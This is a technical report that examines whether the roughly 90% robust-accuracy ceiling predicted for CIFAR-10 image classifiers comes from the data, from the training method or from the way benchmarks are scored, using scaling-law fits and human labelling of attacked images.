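# Irreducible error in adversarial robustness benchmarks: does a ceiling below 100% come from the problem or from the benchmark?

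## What robust accuracy measures and what could hold it below 100%

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier puts it in the wrong class. Networks trained in the ordinary way fail easily under such changes. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked a standard network for the ImageNet photo collection and typically needed only three small computed adjustments to make it misclassify a picture. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes. By 2020 the field had more than 3,000 papers.

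Much of that work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. The best ordinary classifiers label 99.5% of its test pictures correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top model on the main public leaderboard gets 75.28% when an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) predicted that scores would level off near 90% however much computing went into training. Such a ceiling could come from the pictures, from the way networks learn, or from the scoring.

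### The perturbation budget

A perturbation is the change that the attacker adds to a picture. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, measured by a rule called a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of these values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each one independently by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and its usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

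The two budgets are far from equivalent. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full 8 steps makes an ℓ2 change of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times what the ℓ2 test allows. In Bunzel's tally, the listed models average 53% robust accuracy on the ℓ∞ test and 76% on the ℓ2 test, so a score is hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

Neither norm measures how different two images look to people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which a change of ℓ2 size 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, next to random noise of the same size. That change is far larger than any benchmark budget, and benchmark designers rely on small budgets to keep such substitutions out. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses thresholds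 from earlier literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same everywhere within the budget. This is an assumption about the images, and the scoring does not check it.

### Attacks and adversarial training

The standard way to state the problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as a contest between an attacker and a trainer:

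min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its label, δ the perturbation and θ the network's adjustable parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to y. The attacker picks the δ that maximizes the loss, and the trainer picks the θ that minimizes this worst-case loss, averaged over the data (the E). In the formula, y is the label of the picture before the attack, and it counts as the right answer for every δ.

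Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual method for the attacker's half. It computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel value the direction that would raise the loss. It moves every value one fixed step in that direction, then pulls back any value that has left the budget:

new δ = clip( δ + α · sign(gradient), −ε, +ε )

Bartoldson and colleagues train with ε = 8/255, a step α of 2/255, and ten steps from a random start. Suppose a red value was 120 in the original picture and the random start raised it by 7, to 127. The gradient is positive there, so the step takes the change from +7 to +9. That exceeds the budget of 8, so PGD clips the change to +8 and the value becomes 128. A neighbouring value started at 200 and is now 197, a change of −3. Its gradient is negative, so the step takes the change to −5 and the value becomes 195. PGD updates all 3,072 values at once,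 then computes a new gradient at the resulting picture. Ten steps of 2 are enough to move a value across the whole allowed range, from −8 to +8. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

Adversarial training attacks each batch of pictures, using the current network, and then updates the network on the attacked pictures with their original labels. With ten attack steps, each update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, by Bartoldson and colleagues' count. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each picture they tested, and each picture's final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that PGD gets about as far as a gradient-based attack can, though they acknowledged that there might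 be isolated perturbations with much higher loss that following gradients would not find.

### Why the reported score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The budget includes no change at all, so any picture that the classifier mislabels without a perturbation also counts as a robust error. The leaderboard's top model has a clean accuracy (its accuracy without an attacker) of 93.6%, so about 6 of its 25 percentage points of robust error are mistakes it makes without any attack.

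Checking every perturbation exactly is computationally intractable for networks of useful size, so testers run an attack and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that picture, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, since a better attack might have succeeded. Doldo and colleagues observed that PGD with a fixed step size often returns to a perturbation it has already tried and then repeats the same steps forever. That run will never succeed, but one with another starting point or method still could. A score from attacks is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

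A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a given picture. In the method called randomized smoothing, the guarantee holds only with high probability. Pictures without a certificate may still be robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If an attack breaks 2,500 of 10,000 test pictures and certificates cover 4,000, the true figure is between 40% and 75%. Croce and colleagues report only the upper bound from attacks because they consider it usually much closer to the true figure.

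The RobustBench leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) designed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to work without tuning for each new model. The attacks run in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are forms of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and try to increase different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that moves a picture into a different class. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only the network's outputs on up to 5,000 altered versions of each picture. RobustBench also excludes some designs, such as networks that behave randomly, because they tend to make gradient-based attacks less effective without making the network much more robust.

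Weak attacks can only make robust accuracy look too high, because they leave breakable pictures counted as correct. Croce and Hein saw this when they retested over 50 published models and nearly all the scores fell. Weak attacks cannot explain a plateau below 100%, because if the attacks behind a 90% plateau were too weak, the true plateau would be even lower.

### Which label counts as right

After an attacker changes picture x into x′, the tester needs a reference answer to compare with the classifier's answer on x′. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that earlier work used three: the classifier's own answer on x, the true label of x, and the true label of x′. This report calls the true label of x the original label and the true label of x′ the oracle label. RobustBench uses the original label. The term "oracle" refers to the hypothetical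 oracle that Tramèr and colleagues assume can name the class of any picture or say that it has none. In practice, the oracle is a group of people who agree on the answer.

Diochnos and colleagues preferred to define errors using the oracle label, because only that definition guarantees that a counted error is a mistake. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that labels for the perturbed inputs are usually unavailable. The dataset already includes the original labels, which give the same score as oracle labels as long as no perturbation within the budget changes the true class. A perturbation that does change it produces an invalid adversarial image, which is within the budget but no longer shows its original class to a human viewer.

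An example in which each input is one number instead of 3,072 shows how this affects a score. The true class is A for inputs below 0 and B for inputs above 0. The test set has two points, −0.2 (class A) and +0.6 (class B), and ε is 0.3, so the attacker can move the A point anywhere from −0.5 to 0.1 and the B point from 0.3 to 0.9.

A classifier that switches from A to B at exactly 0 is right about every input. When the attacker moves the A point to 0.05, the classifier correctly answers B, but the tester marks it wrong because the point started out as A. The perfect classifier therefore scores 50%. A classifier that switches at 0.2 instead mislabels every input between 0 and 0.2. It still scores 100%, because the attacker cannot move the A point above 0.2 or the B point below it.

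Other scoring rules give other results for the same two classifiers:

| Scoring rule | Threshold at 0 (always correct) | Threshold at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original label, any perturbation within the budget | 50% | 100% |
| Oracle label, any perturbation within the budget | 100% | 50% |
| Original label, only perturbations that keep the true class | 100% | 100% |

The rule in the bottom row comes from Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), who argued in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that a perturbation which changes the true label should not count as adversarial. Their rule stops penalising the correct classifier, but it also gives a perfect score to the classifier with its threshold at 0.2. All of that classifier's mistakes lie where a label-preserving attack on these two points cannot reach, so only the oracle rule detects them.

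Suggala and colleagues also worked out when training for original-label robustness reduces ordinary accuracy. Their margin condition requires that some labelling with the lowest possible ordinary error never changes within ε of any input that can occur in the data. When it holds, minimising ordinary error plus original-label robust error yields a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error. The two-point example meets the condition because the threshold at 0.2 labels both points correctly and does not change within 0.3 of either. Its mistakes between 0 and 0.2 add no ordinary error because the data contain no inputs there. When no such labelling exists and robustness carries enough weight in training, the same minimisation yields a classifier with higher ordinary error. They checked this on simulated data with deliberately noisy labels, where no classifier could get below 30% error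 and the condition held up to a budget of 1. Robust training kept the error at 30% up to that budget, but the error could rise beyond it. They did not settle whether CIFAR-10 meets the condition at the budgets in normal use, and much of the dispute over the ceiling depends on whether it does.

### Three limits behind one word

The *best-classifier limit* is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach on a given distribution of pictures and a given budget. In the example it is 100%, since the threshold at 0.2 reaches it. If the B point moves from +0.6 to +0.3, the limit drops. The attacker can now bring the B point down to 0 and the A point up to 0.1, so both can land on 0.05. A classifier gives only one answer at 0.05, so it must get one of the two points wrong. Overlaps like this arise whenever two inputs of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, which on CIFAR-10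 means that no pixel value differs by more than 16 steps. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) computes the limit for a finite dataset by listing the overlaps, and *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives bounds on it from the geometry of the classes alone. Uncertain labels also lower the limit. If identical inputs carry label A 70% of the time and label B otherwise, no classifier can be right about them more than 70% of the time, even without an attacker. The error that this uncertainty forces on every classifier is the Bayes error.

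The *human-agreement limit* is the highest robust accuracy possible for a classifier that labels every picture, attacked or not, as people do. In the original example it is 50%. Label-changing perturbations lower it, and so do attacks that make a picture unrecognisable. Wrong labels in the test set also lower it, because a classifier that agrees with people is marked wrong for giving the right answer. The human-agreement limit can never exceed the best-classifier limit, because the classifiers considered for that maximum include those that agree with people. If the original labels are correct and the regions around a cat and a dog overlap, a picture in the overlap cannot truly show both, so at least one of the two attacks has produced an invalid image. Invalid images can also occur without overlap, as with the two points at −0.2 and +0.6.

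The *training limit* is the robust accuracy at which a particular training method stops improving as its models, data and computing grow. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to many training runs. They call the error that remains where the curve levels off "irreducible", but it is irreducible only for that method. Everything that limits the best possible classifier also limits the trained one, which loses further accuracy through inadequate learning, caused by an unsuitable network design, poor training images or a loss function that rewards the wrong behavior.

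A training limit can fall on either side of the human-agreement limit. Tramèr and colleagues examined a handwritten-digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at a very large budget of 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. On pictures they had altered by hand within that budget to change the digit, the classifier agreed with people 12% of the time. Like the threshold at 0.2, this real network is guaranteed to keep the original label on some pictures that no longer show that digit.

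### What each reading predicts

If even the best possible classifier could reach only about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, many pictures would have to lie very close to pictures of other classes. Each separate pair in conflict forces one error, so a 10% loss from such pairs would require a fifth of all pictures to have a partner of another class within 16 steps on every pixel value. Anyone with the dataset can check for such pairs. Uncertain labels could not explain the rest of the loss, because Bayes error also lowers clean accuracy, where ordinary classifiers lose only 0.5%. Such a limit would also mean that the optimum computed from the data would be near 90% and that no model could score above it under a thorough attack.

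If human agreement limits robust accuracy to 90%, people shown the attacked pictures would name another class, or none, for about one in ten. Rescoring those pictures by oracle label would move the scores of human-like classifiers towards 100%. The computed optimum could still be close to 100%. A model could also score above 90% on the standard benchmark by keeping the original label on pictures that people would relabel. The threshold at 0.2 is a counterexample to Bartoldson and colleagues' statement that networks, like people, would by definition fail on invalid images except by chance. A network scored by original label can be marked right on an invalid image precisely because its prediction did not respond to the change.

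If only the training method causes the ceiling, people will easily classify the images that fool the network, the computed optimum will be well above 90%, and a different architecture or training procedure will level off at a different accuracy. The shape of the fitted curve doesn't help identify this case, because the curve flattens in the same way whatever the cause.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and today's gap of about 25 points almost certainly has several causes. But the definitions don't require the limit from training to match the limit from human agreement. If both turn out to be near 90%, either that is a coincidence or adversarially trained networks have come to classify attacked images much as people do. If they have, networks and people should also make the same mistakes on the same images.

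## Scaling laws that predict a plateau near 90%

The best published CIFAR-10 scores are about 15 points short of 90%, so the predicted plateau is an extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues based it on a scaling law, a formula that relates a network's performance to its size and the amount of data it trains on. Researchers fit such a formula to many smaller runs and use it to predict the result of a larger one. If the formula includes a constant that neither size nor data can reduce, it also gives a limit on performance.

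### The training runs

The team trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters, all using a standard image-recognition design called WideResNet. In a name such as WideResNet-82-16, the first number is the number of layers and the second is a multiplier for their width.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarial training benefits from many more, so the team generated synthetic ones. Most came from EDM, a diffusion model that removes random noise step by step until an image remains. Running EDM with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 steps produced five levels of image quality. Two other generators, PFGM++ and Discriminator Guidance (DG), produced slightly better images.

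The team graded each source by its Fréchet inception distance, or FID. This measure passes a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal features for the two sets:

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + trace( Σr + Σg − 2(Σr Σg)^½ )

Here μr and μg are the average features of the real and generated pictures, and Σr and Σg are their covariances, which describe how the features vary together. Lower scores are better. The seven sources' scores ranged from 35.54 (EDM with 5 steps) to 1.65 (DG). A perfect generator would score 0, but an imperfect one could too, because two sets of pictures can have the same feature averages and covariances and still differ in other ways.

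Each run used between 5 million and 100 million pictures from one source and trained the network on nearly every picture just once. Runs on three of the sources used at most 30 million. The runs covered 233 combinations of network and dataset.

All of them used ten-step adversarial training with a loss called TRADES:

TRADES loss = (loss on the clean picture) + 5 × (difference between the outputs on the clean and attacked pictures)

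The difference in the second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the network gives both pictures the same class probabilities. Bartoldson and colleagues also computed this loss on test pictures, which they attacked with 40 steps of PGD. Accuracy under that attack tends to be about 1 point higher than under AutoAttack, which takes much longer to run.

### Three ways to fit the runs

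Approach 1 fits a power law to the lowest loss at each level of computation, measured in FLOPs (the number of basic arithmetic operations in a training run). This power law has no constant term, so it falls towards 0 and cannot give a limit. Approach 1 also needs a separate fit for each source of pictures. Those fits showed that picture quality affects how best to use extra computation. With the worst pictures, it was best used mostly to enlarge the network (network size grew as the 0.73 power of computation and dataset size as the 0.27 power). With PFGM++ pictures, the split was closer to even, at 0.56 and 0.43.

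Approach 2 adds a constant and lets picture quality affect it:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

E′ = E × (1 + FID)^p

B′ = B × (1 + FID)^q

L is the test loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E′ remains when both are infinite. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, p = 0.16 and q = −0.28. (Here α is an exponent, unrelated to the step size in PGD.)

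The team first fitted A, B, E, α and β to 40 runs on DG pictures, then held those values fixed and fitted p and q to runs on three grades of EDM pictures. The formula also matched runs on two sources left out of the fitting, PFGM++ and 6-step EDM. It fitted poorly when they included the worst source, 5-step EDM. They also excluded small networks trained on large, good datasets, because these had higher losses than the formula allows. Putting those runs back changed E only from 0.48 to 0.49.

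Approach 3 is a more complicated formula that fits all seven sources at once. It assumes that extra data stops helping sooner when the pictures are poor:

L = A/N^α + ( B/D + (Q × FID)^(κ/β) )^β + E + 0.04 × ln(1 + FID)

Its fitted values are A = 6.0, B = 7000, E = 0.52, Q = 0.007, α = 0.24, β = 0.22 and κ = 0.6.

### From a loss of 0.48 to an accuracy of 90%

The team's best network makes a good test of Approach 2, because it was larger than any network behind the fit and trained on five times as many pictures. It had 366 million parameters and saw 500 million pictures. With an FID of 1.65, E′ is 0.48 × 2.65^0.16, or 0.561, and B′ is 7.53. The predicted loss is then

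L = 0.059 (network size) + 0.075 (data) + 0.561 (constant) = 0.695

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their DG runs:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

A loss of 0.695 gives a predicted accuracy of 73.7%. The real network scored 73.71% on AutoAttack, which is slightly harsher than the attack used to fit the line, so the prediction was probably about a point too low. This is a good forecast for a run that used about six times as much computation as the largest run in the fit.

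With an infinitely large network and unlimited pictures of the same quality, only the constant 0.561 remains, and the line gives 84%. The plateau near 90% also assumes pictures with an FID of 0, which lower the constant to 0.48. No existing generator produces such pictures.

Putting the same inputs into Approach 3 gives lower limits:

| Formula | 366M parameters, 500M pictures, FID 1.65 | Unlimited size and data, FID 1.65 | Unlimited size and data, FID 0 |
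|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 2 | 73.7% | 84% | 90% |
| Approach 3 | 73.0% | 79% | 87% |

The two formulas differ by less than one percentage point for an existing network, but at the limit they differ by 5 points for the best available images and by 3 for perfect ones.

### What the prediction depends on

Much of the predicted limit comes from the choice of formula. For PFGM++ images, Approach 1 predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 FLOPs, about 7,000 times the compute used for the best network. Approach 2 predicts 0.61 at the same compute, and its predicted loss for those images never falls below 0.56 with any amount of compute, so Approach 1 predicts a loss lower than Approach 2 allows. On the accuracy line, the predictions of Approaches 1 and 2 at 10^25 FLOPs are 88% and 80%, respectively.

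In Approach 2, the step from an FID of 1.65 to 0 adds 6 points, but no run tested it. The runs used to fit p and q cover FIDs between 1.65 and 6.79. Over that range, a different formula for the constant, 0.528 × FID^0.122, stays within 0.004 of the fitted one at all four sources. This changes accuracy by about 0.3 points, too little to settle which formula is right. At an FID of 0, however, the alternative gives a constant of 0 and therefore no floor. The alternative is probably too optimistic, since it drops very steeply as FID approaches 0, but the training runs alone cannot rule it out.

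FID may also be the wrong quantity to extrapolate. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, suggest that image quality might not be the main reason synthetic data helps. They cite an earlier observation that diffusion-generated images are easier to classify than real ones. If this is why synthetic data helps, a generator that reproduced CIFAR-10 perfectly, including its difficult images, might raise robust accuracy less than the formula predicts.

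The straight line from loss to accuracy is another weak point. The DG runs used to fit it had losses between about 0.73 and 0.94 by the Approach 2 formula, which correspond to accuracies between 71% and 56%. The 90% prediction extends the line to a loss of 0.48. The line reaches 100% at a loss of 0.34 and 126% at a loss of 0, so the true relationship must bend somewhere. If it starts to bend at a loss above 0.48, the predicted plateau changes.

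Because the TRADES loss combines clean and attacked performance, two networks with the same loss can differ in robustness. For example, a loss of 0.48 could be a clean loss of 0.13 plus 5 × 0.07, or a clean loss of 0.38 plus 5 × 0.02. The second network's outputs change much less under attack, but it assigns less probability to the right answer on clean inputs. The line holds only while the balance between the two parts stays roughly the same as in the fitted runs.

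Some of the remaining loss may not come from mistakes. The training recipe includes label smoothing, which trains the network to give the labelled class a probability of about 91% instead of 100%. A network that did this on every picture, attacked or not, would make no errors, but its loss against the unsmoothed labels would still be about 0.09.

### Why the floor describes the training method

Even a perfect fit would describe only the training method used in the runs. In the earlier one-number example, a method that always produced the threshold at 0, regardless of the number of training examples, would level off at 50%, even though the threshold at 0.2 scores 100%.

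If a method really levelled off at 90%, the best classifier would score at least 90%, so a plateau sets a lower bound on the best-classifier limit but no upper bound. Bartoldson and colleagues write in their abstract that "perfect robustness is impossible", which their scaling laws cannot show. They also make a narrower claim elsewhere in the paper, that state-of-the-art techniques cannot solve the benchmark even with infinite computing power, and this is closer to what the fits support.

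Their second argument is that their estimate of average human accuracy, 90.46%, almost matches the predicted plateau. The match depends on choosing Approach 2 and an FID of 0, since the other three limits in the table lie between 79% and 87%.

### The record since 2024

The network used to test Approach 2 was a WideResNet-94-16, which RobustBench still ranked first on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget in 2026. It scored 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for the network that Mądry and colleagues introduced, 65.87% for the best entry from 2020 and 70.69% for a 2023 network trained on 50 million synthetic pictures. Its training used 500 million pictures, drawn with repeats from a pool of 300 million different synthetic ones, with one real CIFAR-10 picture mixed in for every seven synthetic ones.

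According to the scaling laws, the 2023 network was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of its size on more images, and reached 71.59%.

The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the top model is out of date. That model uses MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the 73.71% network to suppress small variations in its internal features. The operation also makes gradients less useful to an attacker. RobustBench lists a stronger attack that replaces the operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, which lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 defended models in this category of the leaderboard, none from later than 2024.

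A higher score exists outside the leaderboard. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% on AutoAttack, which appears to be the highest published score that still stands. They used vision transformers, networks that split a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Their results come from one set of 50 million synthetic pictures, mixed with real ones:

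| Network | Training epochs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (the 2023 network) | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 74.97% |

The smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, has about a third as many parameters as the WideResNet. It also needed a different training recipe, since it reached only 75% accuracy on clean images with the optimizer that WideResNets normally use. It did best when the second term of the TRADES loss had a weight of 3 instead of 5. A formula fitted to one kind of network trained with one recipe cannot predict the effect of changing either.

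Wu and colleagues also measured how much the synthetic pictures contribute. Under a 40-step PGD attack, ViT-B/2 scored 56.9% when trained on real CIFAR-10 pictures alone and 73.6% on synthetic ones alone. A mixture with 90% synthetic pictures scored 73.8%.

Huang and colleagues then improved the same ViT-B/2 without making it larger or adding training images. They trained its internal features on an attacked image to resemble those of a diffusion model given a noisy copy of the clean image. This raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and its clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. The method gained 2.4 points for a WideResNet trained without synthetic images, so its benefit seems to overlap partly with the benefit of synthetic images.

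These gains show that the 2024 recipe was not the best available, but they don't show whether the plateau has moved. A better network or recipe might reduce A or B in the formula, so that accuracy approaches the same limit sooner, or it might reduce E and raise the limit. Telling these cases apart would take a new grid of runs with several network sizes and datasets, which neither study includes.

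### How slowly scaling helps

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect pictures (an FID of 0). That is about 700 million times the computation behind their best network, and would take 25,000 high-end AI chips roughly 3,000 years. Approach 2 allocates this computation to a network of about 3 trillion parameters and about 45 trillion pictures, and predicts an accuracy of 88.7%. Its limit is 89.8%, just below the human estimate, so it predicts that no amount of computation would fully reach human performance. The 10^30 figure is roughly the computation needed to come within a point or two.

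With these exponents, a tenfold increase in computation, divided optimally between network size and data, shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by about 24%. If picture quality stayed the same, the first tenfold increase would improve the 73.71% network by about 2.4 percentage points, and the next would add about 1.8.

An earlier study found even slower growth. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They varied the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the data included a million synthetic pictures. They then took the best AutoAttack score at each level of computation and fitted

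accuracy = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

With this exponent, a tenfold increase in computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise a score of 60% to 61.4%. The formula has no ceiling and would pass 100% after about 22 further tenfold increases, so it can only describe the range of the runs, which spanned two orders of magnitude of computation. Within that range, it explained about three quarters of the variation in the best scores. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts a plateau at 90%. It also leaves out image quality, although the scores depended heavily on synthetic data.

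Debenedetti and colleagues also rebuilt a published recipe with a reported score of 63.58% and got only 59.92%, despite carefully checking the code and settings. If two versions of nominally the same recipe can differ by 3.7 points, a 3-point difference between predicted plateaus is weak evidence about the underlying problem.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes both CIFAR-10 studies as concluding that scale alone is not a full solution in vision. It also warns that results from a few model sizes at fixed computation support only limited conclusions, because more computation for the attacker or the defender could change them. The CIFAR-10 formulas have no term for the attacker's computation or for the computation a model uses when it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that using more computation when answering can make models much more robust if their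 training has prepared them to use it, though most of its tests involved small models that handle both images and text.

### Scaling ordinary training data

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked at a different kind of scaling. They tested 36 existing models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. Their attacks had no size limit and made no use of a model's gradients. They included colour shifts, patterned masks laid over the picture, blur and other corruptions, and artistic versions of the same objects. The team measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change:

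attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log10(number of training pictures)

Ten times as much data lowered the rate by about 3 points, while a model ten times larger lowered it by about 13. Large models usually train on large datasets, so the team also fitted both factors together. Ten times the data then lowered the rate by only 0.5 points, and ten times the size lowered it by 12.5. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures, fewer than many of the models it beat had used. These formulas have no floor either, and they cannot be used to test the CIFAR-10 plateau because the attacks they describe are too different from 8/255 pixel changes.

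The study also had six people sort photographs into ten classes without a time limit, with 25 pictures at each of four mask strengths, including no mask. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every strength, so the masked pictures still showed their original class. With the strongest mask, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right. An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even with the faintest mask, but it came close to human accuracy after training on similar masks.

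However, Zimmerli and colleagues did not design the masks to defeat a particular network, whereas AutoAttack searches for the changes that a given network handles worst. When that network has learned to ignore meaningless noise, the changes that defeat it may also affect people. People who can see through a mask might therefore still fail to recognise the pictures that defeated the 73.71% network.

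## How people label the images that defeat the best model

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group then labelled all 2,629, in both attacked and clean versions.

### How the team collected the labels

The raters worked at home or in the office over several days, using a web application that presented the pictures in batches of 100. For each picture, they first saw the attacked version, chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. They then saw the clean version and did the same. The instructions reserved low confidence for pictures whose class was very hard to work out, so raters could choose "high" without being certain. A running score showed how often they had been right and how often they had agreed with the network.

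GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures and text, also labelled the attacked versions. It labelled 1,160 of them correctly (44.12%), while the three people averaged about 64%. In a trial on some of the pictures, a prompt warning GPT-4 about possible attacks improved its accuracy by about 5%. The team kept the simpler prompt because the people had not received such detailed guidance. They report no GPT-4 results for the clean versions, so its 56% error rate could come from the attack or from the difficulty of reading 32 × 32 pixel pictures.

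### Which pictures count as invalid

The team counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They did not want a single lucky guess to make a picture valid. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid pictures are 28% of those that beat the network and 7.3% of the whole test set.

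Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the invalid pictures, about 284, "deceptive", meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In the published examples, the attack seems to have added features of birds, deer or dogs that the clean pictures lack, so that a cat resembles a bird and a bird resembles a deer. The team describes the other 443 or so as "ambiguous", meaning that they show no clear object. But this group contains all the remaining invalid pictures, so it would also include any on which people agreed on a wrong class that differed from the network's.

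The rule is lenient in some cases. Suppose an attacked image of a horse looks equally like a horse and a dog, and all four raters choose between the two at random with low confidence. At least two will say "horse" in 11 cases out of 16, so the rule will usually count the image as valid. It also counts an image as valid if one of three raters confidently names the original class and the other two confidently name another.

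In other cases the rule is too strict because it ignores how people labelled the clean versions. An attacked picture of a frog counts as an invalid adversarial image even if nobody could recognise the frog before the attack. The number of pictures whose apparent class the attack changed could therefore be higher or lower than 727.

### How 64% becomes 90%

Nobody labelled the 7,371 pictures on which the network withstood the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of them right. The average person correctly labelled about 1,675 of the other 2,629, which brings the total to 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. They calculated the scores without invalid pictures in the same way, using the 9,273 pictures that remain. The average person was right on about 1,574 of the 1,902 valid pictures that the network got wrong under attack.

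| What the score counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network, all pictures | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Network, invalid pictures removed | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| GPT-4, assumed right on the other 7,371 | (7,371 + 1,160) / 10,000 | 85.31% |
| Average person, same assumption | (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 | 90.46% |
| Average person, invalid pictures removed | (7,371 + 1,574) / 9,273 | 96.46% |

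Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score by about 6 points and leaves an error of 20.5%. Of the 26.3 points of error on the original test set, 7.3 come from invalid pictures and 19.0 from pictures that still show their class by the team's rule. Most of today's gap to 100% is therefore a failure of the network.

Scoring by oracle label gives a similar result. On a deceptive picture, the network's answer matches the one most labellers gave, so it would count as correct. Leaving out the ambiguous pictures and counting the deceptive ones as correct gives the network a score of 7,655 out of 9,557, or 80.1%. This still assumes that people would agree with the network on the 7,371 pictures nobody labelled.

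Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the human error of roughly 10% to invalid pictures, but they counted only 7.3% of the test set as invalid. The average person made about 954 errors, about 626 on invalid pictures and 328 on valid ones. A classifier that gave the original label on every valid picture and failed on every invalid one would score 92.73%. That is a better estimate of the limit set by these pictures than the average person's score of 90.46%, which also reflects mistakes on pictures the team considered readable.

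### Mistakes that people also make without an attack

The clean versions help separate the effect of the attack from the difficulty of the pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues write that average human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, and that every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21%. They do not specify in the text whether these are relative falls or percentage points. The two readings give somewhat different results for the average person:

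| | If the fall is 25 points | If the fall is 25% of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 2,629 clean pictures | 89% | 85% |
| Errors on the clean pictures | about 300 | about 400 |
| Additional errors on the attacked pictures | about 660 | about 560 |

On either reading, the attack accounts for roughly 60% to 70% of the human error. The rest, 3 or 4 points on the full test set, is no larger than the error people made on the same pictures without an attack. These are net figures, so if someone misread a clean picture but guessed the attacked version correctly, that would hide one of the errors the attack caused.

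Raters saw each clean picture right after its attacked version, which probably made the fall look larger because they could use the second look to correct themselves. Showing the two versions to different people would avoid this.

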